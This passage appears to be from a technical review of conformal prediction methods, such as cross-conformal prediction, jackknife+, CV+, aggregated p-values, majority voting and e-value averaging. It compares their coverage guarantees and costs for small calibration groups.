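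A poor estimate of τ(x) can reduce coverage for some cases even when marginal coverage remains valid. In the paper's simulation, coverage in the worst-served 10% of cases was 90% when τ(x) was the true quantile, but fell to 84%, 75% and finally 59% as more noise was mixed in. Marginal coverage remained valid throughout.

On real data, the method used half of its 2,048 calibration examples to estimate τ(x). For one of the scores, coverage in the worst slab of the feature space rose from 78% to 88% on average over twelve datasets, against a target of 90%. The adjustment also made the prediction sets smaller for easy cases and larger for hard ones. For that score on a dataset about households, the median volume of the sets fell by 16%, but the mean rose by 51%.

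### When the extra split costs too much

These tests provide little evidence about groups with 20 calibration examples. If the regression must estimate such a group's score level from the group's own examples, it uses only half of them. The other half are used to compute a pooled threshold, but barely affect it. The group's coverage then varies roughly as much as if it had only 10 calibration examples.

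The user could instead compute a separate threshold for each group from the rectified scores, which restores each group's guarantee but leaves fewer scores per threshold. The next table shows the effect of losing about half of a group's scores, for a 90% target and exponentially distributed scores. The sizes were chosen so that rounding doesn't affect the results.

| Scores before the extra split | Scores after | Standard deviation of coverage | Added average width |
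|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9 | 6.5 → 9.0 points | 11% |
| 39 | 19 | 4.7 → 6.5 | 5% |
| 199 | 99 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 1% |

The rectified score has to shorten intervals by about 10% in the group of 19 to make up for the lost scores, but by only 1% in the group of 199. Even when the widths end up equal, coverage is less stable, because its spread depends on the number of scores, not their quality. A group with fewer than 18 scores can't be split evenly, because half of them are too few for a finite threshold.

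A user can avoid this problem by estimating τ(x) from the large groups only and keeping every calibration example from the small group for its threshold. This preserves the small group's guarantee, but helps only if the features predict error sizes in the same way across groups. The paper on rectified scores instead tests estimating τ(x) from cross-validated scores on the training data, which leaves the whole calibration set for the threshold. Worst-slab coverage improved on most datasets, but the method had to train ten additional models. On the household data, computing time rose from 0.6 to 104 seconds.

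## Combining many data splits and resamples

Training a model several times can also give a group more calibration scores. If 25% of the data is held out for calibration, a group of 40 labelled examples gets 10 scores, because the other 30 examples are used for fitting. Dividing the data into four quarters and training four models, each with a different quarter held out, gives the group 40 scores, one for each example from a model that was not trained on it.

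Repeated splitting removes the luck of a single split, but the group still has the same 40 examples. If those examples are unusually easy to predict, the thresholds will tend to be too low however the data are split.

Suppose the group shares a model with thousands of other cases, so its scores hardly depend on the split. For exponential scores and a 90% target, the options compare as follows:

| Use of the 40 examples | Average excess of the threshold | Expected coverage | Standard deviation of coverage |
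|---|---|---|---|
| One 25% split, 10 scores | 27% | 90.9% | 8.3 points |
| Average of the thresholds from all possible 25% splits | 27% | 93.8% | 3.4 |
| All 40 scores ranked together | 6% | 90.2% | 4.6 |

In this example, the choice of split causes 78% of the variance of a single threshold, and averaging over many splits removes that part. Averaging does not remove the bias, because each threshold is 27% too high in expectation. Ranking all 40 scores together reduces both the variance and the bias, and lowers the chance of coverage below 80% from 11% with one split to 2.8%.

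Averaging thresholds doesn't help when the group is too small in every split. With a 15% split, the group of 40 has six calibration examples, so its threshold is infinite, and so is the average across splits. Pooling the scores from all the splits does help, because 40 examples are well above the minimum of nine needed for a finite threshold.

### Cross-conformal prediction

Scores from different models are not strictly comparable, since one model may be slightly better than another. Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*, avoids this problem by comparing the new case with each example under the same model:

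1. Divide the data into K parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, fit a model on the other folds and use it to score the examples in the fold.
3. For a new case and a candidate outcome, compute the candidate's score under each of the K models.
4. Count the examples, over all folds, whose score is at least as large as the candidate's score under the same model. Add 1 and divide by n+1 to get a p-value.
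5. Include the candidate in the prediction set if the p-value exceeds α.

This takes K model fits. For separate calibration by group, the user counts only the group's own examples and divides by n_g+1.

Vovk tested the method with five and ten folds on 4,601 emails, some of them spam. He measured the model's average confidence, where confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value. Over eight random divisions of the data, the standard deviation of this average was 0.11 percentage points with a single split and 0.05 with either number of folds. Error rates were close to the requested ones, but Vovk had no proof of validity at the time.

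He also tried Fisher's method, a standard formula for combining independent p-values. It gave badly wrong error rates, because p-values from different folds all concern the same new case and depend heavily on one another.

When there are many more examples than folds, the cross-conformal p-value is almost equal to the average of the K p-values from the separate folds. In a small group, they can differ widely. With 40 examples in ten folds, each fold has four examples, so its p-value is at least 1/5. The average then never falls to 0.1, and the interval is infinite. The cross-conformal p-value can be as low as 1/41. Software that averages the folds' p-values can therefore give an infinite interval even when a group has enough data for a finite one.

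### Averaging p-values over random splits

Carlsson, Eklund and Norinder (2014), in *Aggregated Conformal Prediction*, replace the folds with any number of random splits or bootstrap resamples. Each split or resample needs its own model fit and gives its own p-value. The prediction set contains the outcomes whose average p-value exceeds α.

They predicted the activity of chemical compounds against two proteins, with datasets of 230 and 198 compounds, and averaged over 100 splits. With support vector machines, average coverage over 50 repetitions was:

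| Dataset | Target | One split | 100 splits averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 compounds | 80% | 79.9% | 91.7% |
| 230 compounds | 90% | 88.9% | 96.4% |
| 198 compounds | 80% | 77.9% | 82.9% |
| 198 compounds | 90% | 88.4% | 92.6% |

Averaging made interval widths more stable and the narrow intervals more reliable. On the larger dataset at an 80% target, the narrowest quarter of intervals missed 46% of outcomes with one split and 21% with averaging. However, averaging led to over-coverage. The median width on that dataset rose from 1.26 to 1.69, although averaging prevented some extremely wide intervals.

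Carlsson and colleagues give an argument for why averaging reduces variance to a third. A single split includes an outcome right at the edge of the interval about half the time, and a yes-or-no result with equal chances has a variance of 1/4. In large samples, the share of resamples that include the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12. However, the argument applies to this share, and the final prediction set must still either include the outcome or leave it out.

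Part of the over-coverage comes from the 1 that each split adds to its count for the new case. In the group of 40 with 10 calibration examples per split, suppose c of the 40 scores are at least as large as the candidate's. The p-value averaged over all splits is then (c/4 + 1)/11, which is at or below 0.1 only if c is zero, so the threshold is the largest of the 40 scores. Expected coverage is 40/41, or 97.6%, and with exponential scores the threshold is on average 86% too high. Averaging p-values gives a much wider interval than ranking the 40 scores together, even when all the models are identical.

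This effect is smaller with larger calibration sets. In the larger dataset, which has 55 calibration compounds per split, it would raise coverage at the 90% target to only about 91%. Most of the excess coverage in that dataset probably comes from differences between the fitted models.

### Unstable models

Linusson, Norinder and colleagues (2017) explain in *On the calibration of aggregated conformal predictors* how differences between the p-values from different splits distort their average. For the true outcome, the p-value from one split is approximately uniform between 0 and 1, which makes the error rate correct. If every split gives the same p-value, the average is uniform too. If the p-values differ, high and low values partly cancel, and the average tends to lie near the middle.

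For example, the average of two independent p-values is at or below 0.1 with probability 2%, so coverage at a 90% target is 98%. With ten independent p-values, the probability is one in 3.6 million. At targets below 50%, averaging makes coverage too low instead of too high. Two independent p-values average at most 0.6 with probability 68%, so a user who asks for 40% coverage gets 32%.

Linusson and colleagues tested ten-fold cross-conformal prediction with support vector machines, which change little when the training data change slightly, and with random forests of only five trees, which change a lot. The p-values stayed nearly uniform for the support vector machines but bunched in the middle for the random forests. The separate folds were well calibrated in both cases, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the bunching.

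Taking the median of the p-values was also too cautious at high coverage targets, though less so than taking the mean. Two formulas that combine p-values through the chi-squared and normal distributions gave too many errors at those targets.

### Where the 1 − 2α bound comes from

At a 90% target, averaging independent p-values gives intervals that are too cautious, but averaging dependent ones can give intervals that miss too often. Suppose there are two splits. Whenever the first p-value is below 0.2, the second is 0.2 minus the first, and otherwise the two are equal. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but their average is exactly 0.1 in 20% of cases, so coverage is 80% instead of 90%.

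It can't be any lower, however many splits there are. We can show this by giving each p-value p a penalty of 2 − p/α, or zero if that is negative. The penalty is 2 at p = 0, 1 at p = α, and 0 from p = 2α upwards. It is convex in p, so the average penalty is at least the penalty of the average p-value. If the average p-value is at or below α, the average penalty is therefore at least 1.

For a uniform p-value, the expected penalty is the area of a triangle with height 2 and base 2α, which is 2α. A non-negative quantity with mean 2α can reach 1 with probability at most 2α. Hence

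coverage ≥ 1 − 2α.

Solari and Djordjilović (2021), in *Multi Split Conformal Prediction*, trace this result to a 1982 paper by Rüschendorf and list several ensemble methods whose guarantees depend on it. Carlsson and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that an average of valid p-values is automatically valid at level α.

A user who needs guaranteed 90% coverage can request 95%. If the scores are exponentially distributed, this raises the true quantile by 30%. A finite threshold also requires at least 19 scores instead of 9.

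### CV+ and jackknife+

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, developed two closely related methods that always return a single interval. CV+ works with K folds:

1. For each example i, take the model fitted without its fold and compute the absolute error Rᵢ.
2. For a new case, let the same model make a prediction, and form an interval of that prediction plus or minus Rᵢ.
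3. Sort the n lower ends and take the one at rank ⌊α(n+1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Sort the n upper ends and take the one at rank ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉.

Jackknife+ puts one example in each fold, so it needs n model fits. In the group of 40, the interval runs from the 4th smallest lower end to the 37th smallest upper end. If all the models make the same prediction, the interval is that prediction plus or minus the 37th smallest error.

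The older jackknife uses the same errors but centres the interval on a model fitted to all the data. That model is fitted to one more example than the models that produced the errors, as *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) points out, so its error on a new case is not quite comparable with theirs. This usually hardly matters, but Barber and colleagues construct a fitting procedure that is always worse with n examples than with n−1, for which the jackknife has zero coverage.

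Jackknife+ intervals always cover the new outcome with probability at least 1 − 2α. The proof sets up a tournament among the n examples and the new case. For each pair, a model fitted without either one predicts both outcomes, and the one with the larger error wins. If the interval misses the new case, that case must have won at least (1−α)(n+1) of its comparisons.

With 40 examples there are 41 players, and the interval misses the new case only if that case wins at least 37 of its 40 games, and so loses at most three. Suppose s players each lose at most three games. They play s(s−1)/2 games among themselves, and each game has a loser, so s(s−1)/2 is at most 3s, which means s is at most 7. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 41 players, so the interval misses it with probability at most 7/41, or 17.1%.

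If all the models were the same, the errors would form a single ranking and only four players could win at least 37 games, which gives the usual 4/41. The larger number is possible because each game uses a different model, so A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Barber and colleagues show that such cycles can bring coverage close to 1 − 2α, but their example uses a contrived procedure and shows coverage below 90% only with tens of thousands of examples. They also prove that coverage is close to the target when the fitting procedure is stable, and coverage was generally close to the target in their experiments.

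CV+ is cheaper but has a slightly weaker guarantee:

coverage ≥ 1 − 2α − min{2(1−1/K)/(n/K+1), (1−K/n)/(K+1)}.

At a 90% target with ten folds, the guaranteed minimum coverage of CV+ is 78% for 1,000 examples and 73% for 40. Its intervals also tend to be slightly wider than those of jackknife+, because each model has less training data.

A more cautious variant, jackknife-minmax, guarantees the full 1−α coverage. It takes the lowest and highest of the n predictions and extends them by the usual quantile of the errors. Barber and colleagues found it generally too conservative.

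### Coverage from one particular dataset

These guarantees average over datasets, while a clinic has only one. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, ask which methods also give good coverage with high probability for the dataset at hand. With K folds of m examples each, they prove that CV+ has an error rate of at most

2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m)

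with probability at least 1−δ.

The reason is that the examples in one fold are not used to fit that fold's model. Given the model, their errors are independent draws, so in a large fold their distribution is close to the true one. The factor of two for averaged p-values then applies. In jackknife+, every example is used to fit the models that score all the others, so the errors are not independent, and a single unlucky feature of the dataset can affect all of them.

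Bian and Barber construct a procedure that gives each training example a code and adds up the codes. The total determines whether a prediction is sensible or far off. For a share of datasets close to α, every leave-one-out error is small but almost every new prediction is far off. Coverage is near zero for those datasets and near 100% for the rest, so average coverage is still about 1−α.

Their simulations show a milder form of the problem. They fitted linear regressions with almost no penalty to 500 examples, using 125 to 1,000 features. At 500 features, where the fit is most sensitive to individual examples, jackknife+ had error rates well above the 10% target on many datasets, while CV+ with 20 folds was too conservative. Both methods stayed near the target at the other feature counts.

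The CV+ formula gives no useful guarantee for small groups. With ten folds of 100 examples each and 95% confidence, it guarantees only 47% coverage at a 90% target. With folds of 10, the square-root term alone exceeds 1, so the formula guarantees no coverage at all. Jackknife+ is less risky than its worst case suggests for a small group that shares a model with thousands of other cases, because omitting one of the group's examples barely changes the model. The group's coverage then varies roughly according to the Beta law for n_g scores.

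### Out-of-bag scores

Some models, such as random forests, are already ensembles. Each tree in the forest learns from a bootstrap sample, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. The trees that did not see an example can score it, so one forest provides out-of-sample scores for the whole dataset without refitting.

Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2021), in *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods*, combine this idea with quantile regression in a method called QOOB:

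1. Fit a forest of trees that estimate quantiles of the outcome.
2. For each training example, use only the trees that omitted it to estimate a lower and an upper quantile, and score the example by its signed distance from this band.
3. For a new case, score each candidate outcome against the band from the same subset of trees.
4. Compare the two scores for every training example, and apply the cross-conformal rule.

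The method has provable coverage of at least 1 − 2α, but only if the number of trees is random. The proof uses a hypothetical procedure that draws bootstrap samples from all n+1 cases, including the new one, and keeps only the samples that omit the new case. With 1,000 planned samples, the number kept is random and averages about 368. In practice people fix the number of trees, and coverage is typically close to 1 − α.

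Gupta and colleagues tested QOOB on six public datasets, each time with 768 training cases. Its average interval width was the smallest or close to the smallest among the methods they compared.

### Voting

Solari and Djordjilović combine prediction sets instead of p-values. The user runs split conformal prediction on many splits and keeps the outcomes that appear in more than a share τ of the sets. Each split needs its own model fit and an error rate of α(1−τ).

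For a majority vote, τ is one half, so each split's interval needs 95% coverage for an overall target of 90%. The expected share of intervals that miss the true outcome is then at most 5%. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least half of them miss it is at most 5%/0.5, or 10%. This gives the 1−α guarantee whatever the dependence between splits.

Each split therefore needs 19 of the group's 40 examples for calibration. If the group's scores don't depend on the split and the number of splits is very large, the majority threshold is the 39th smallest of the 40 scores. Expected coverage is then 95.1%, and for exponential scores the threshold is 42% too high. Requiring an outcome to appear in every set is far worse for small groups, because with 51 splits each set needs an error rate of about 0.2%, which takes at least 509 calibration examples.

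Solari and Djordjilović predicted crime rates from 200 communities using 51 splits. Majority voting was too conservative to do as well as a single split. A less strict version gave intervals that were about as wide as those from a single split but varied much less. However, it assumes that the number of splits whose intervals miss the true outcome has a distribution of a certain shape, which isn't guaranteed.

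### Averaging e-values

Two papers from 2026 avoid the factor of two by averaging e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the candidate outcome is the true one. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so a prediction set of all outcomes with e-values below 1/α contains the true outcome with probability at least 1−α. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on one another, so averaging keeps the full guarantee.

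Alami, Zakharia and Ben Taieb (2026), in *Set-Preserving Calibration from Conformal P-Values to E-Values*, convert each fold's p-value into an e-value. A simple conversion at a 90% target gives an e-value of 10 if the p-value is at most 0.1 and 0 otherwise. An outcome is excluded only if its average e-value across folds reaches 10, which requires its p-value to be at most 0.1 in every fold. The prediction set is therefore the union of all the folds' sets, which can be very wide.

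To shorten the sets, Alami and colleagues compare the average with U/α, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This preserves the full guarantee. With the simple conversion, an outcome enters the set if the share of folds that reject it is below U. Averaged over U, both coverage and set length equal the average over the separate folds. For the group of 40 in four folds of 10, coverage is 90.9% and, with a shared stable model, the excess width is 27%, the same as for a single split. The user loses the narrower intervals that 40 scores could provide, and the length of any one interval depends on a random draw.

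The paper's conversion replaces the jump from 10 to 0 with a smooth curve adapted to the fold size. It never gives larger sets than the simple conversion, and the two converge as the folds grow. At a 90% target, each fold needs at least 10 calibration examples. Sizes such as 19 and 29 don't work because (m+1)α must not be a whole number, where m is the number of calibration examples in the fold and α is 0.1.

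The choice of conversion can greatly affect the length of the prediction sets. With ten folds and a random forest on Boston house prices, the average length was 9.8 with the new conversion and between 54 and 67 with three standard ones. Coverage was about 90% for all four. The true gap may be larger, because Alami and colleagues measured lengths within a bounded range and some of the sets may be unbounded.

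They also report much shorter sets than ordinary cross-conformal prediction when both methods guarantee 80% coverage. This comparison favours the new method, because its actual coverage was close to 80%, while cross-conformal prediction with this guarantee usually covers about 90%.

An e-value computed directly from the scores can be very inefficient. Alami and colleagues show that, for one proposal from 2024, the threshold equals the sum of the calibration scores divided by α(n+1) − 1. With 20 exponential scores of mean 1 and α = 0.1, the threshold averages 18.2, while the true 90% quantile is 2.3.

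In *Aggregation in conformal e-classification*, Vovk (2026) studies averages over folds and over repeated random splits. Random splits let the user choose any proportion of the data for calibration, while K folds fix it at 1/K. No number of folds worked well in every setting, so he also tries averaging over all possible proportions. The experiments use simulated labels without features, so they provide little evidence about real prediction problems.

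### Costs and coverage group by group

The next table shows what each method needs at a 90% target. The last column applies when the user calibrates each group separately.

| Method | What it combines | Model fits | Proved coverage | Group examples for a finite interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-conformal, CV+ | Out-of-fold scores | K | 80%, less a term that shrinks with n | 9 in total |
| Jackknife+ | Leave-one-out scores | n | 80% | 9 in total |
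| Aggregated | P-values | one per split | 80% | 9 per split |
| QOOB | Out-of-bag scores | one forest | 80% | 9 in total |
| Majority vote | Prediction sets | one per split | 90% | 19 per split |
| Averaged e-values | E-values | K | 90% | 10 per fold |

Jackknife+ takes less computation for a single small group than the table implies. A group of 40 needs only the 40 models that each omit one of its members, even if the whole dataset has 10,000 examples. But the user has to store all 40 models and run each one on every new case in the group.

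*Synergy Conformal Prediction* (Gauraha and Spjuth, 2021) averages the scores of several models on one shared calibration set. The average is itself a conformity score, so the full 1−α guarantee holds, even when each group has its own threshold. Averaging may improve the model, but a group with 10 calibration examples still has only 10 scores for setting its threshold.

The published proofs for the methods in the table concern marginal coverage, and Bian and Barber explicitly leave label-conditional coverage aside. But several of the arguments also apply to groups fixed in advance. Voting and averaging p-values or e-values require only that each split is valid within the group, which Mondrian calibration ensures. The jackknife+ tournament argument also works within one group if the fitting procedure treats all its members alike. For a group of 40, it guarantees coverage of at least 34/41,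 or 82.9%, at a 90% target.

Fewer experiments test these methods by group. Gauraha and Spjuth used separate p-values for each label and included three-fold cross-conformal prediction in their comparison, but they judged validity by the error rate over all labels. The other experiments described here report overall coverage, so they don't show how well any of these methods works for a group with 20 or 50 examples.
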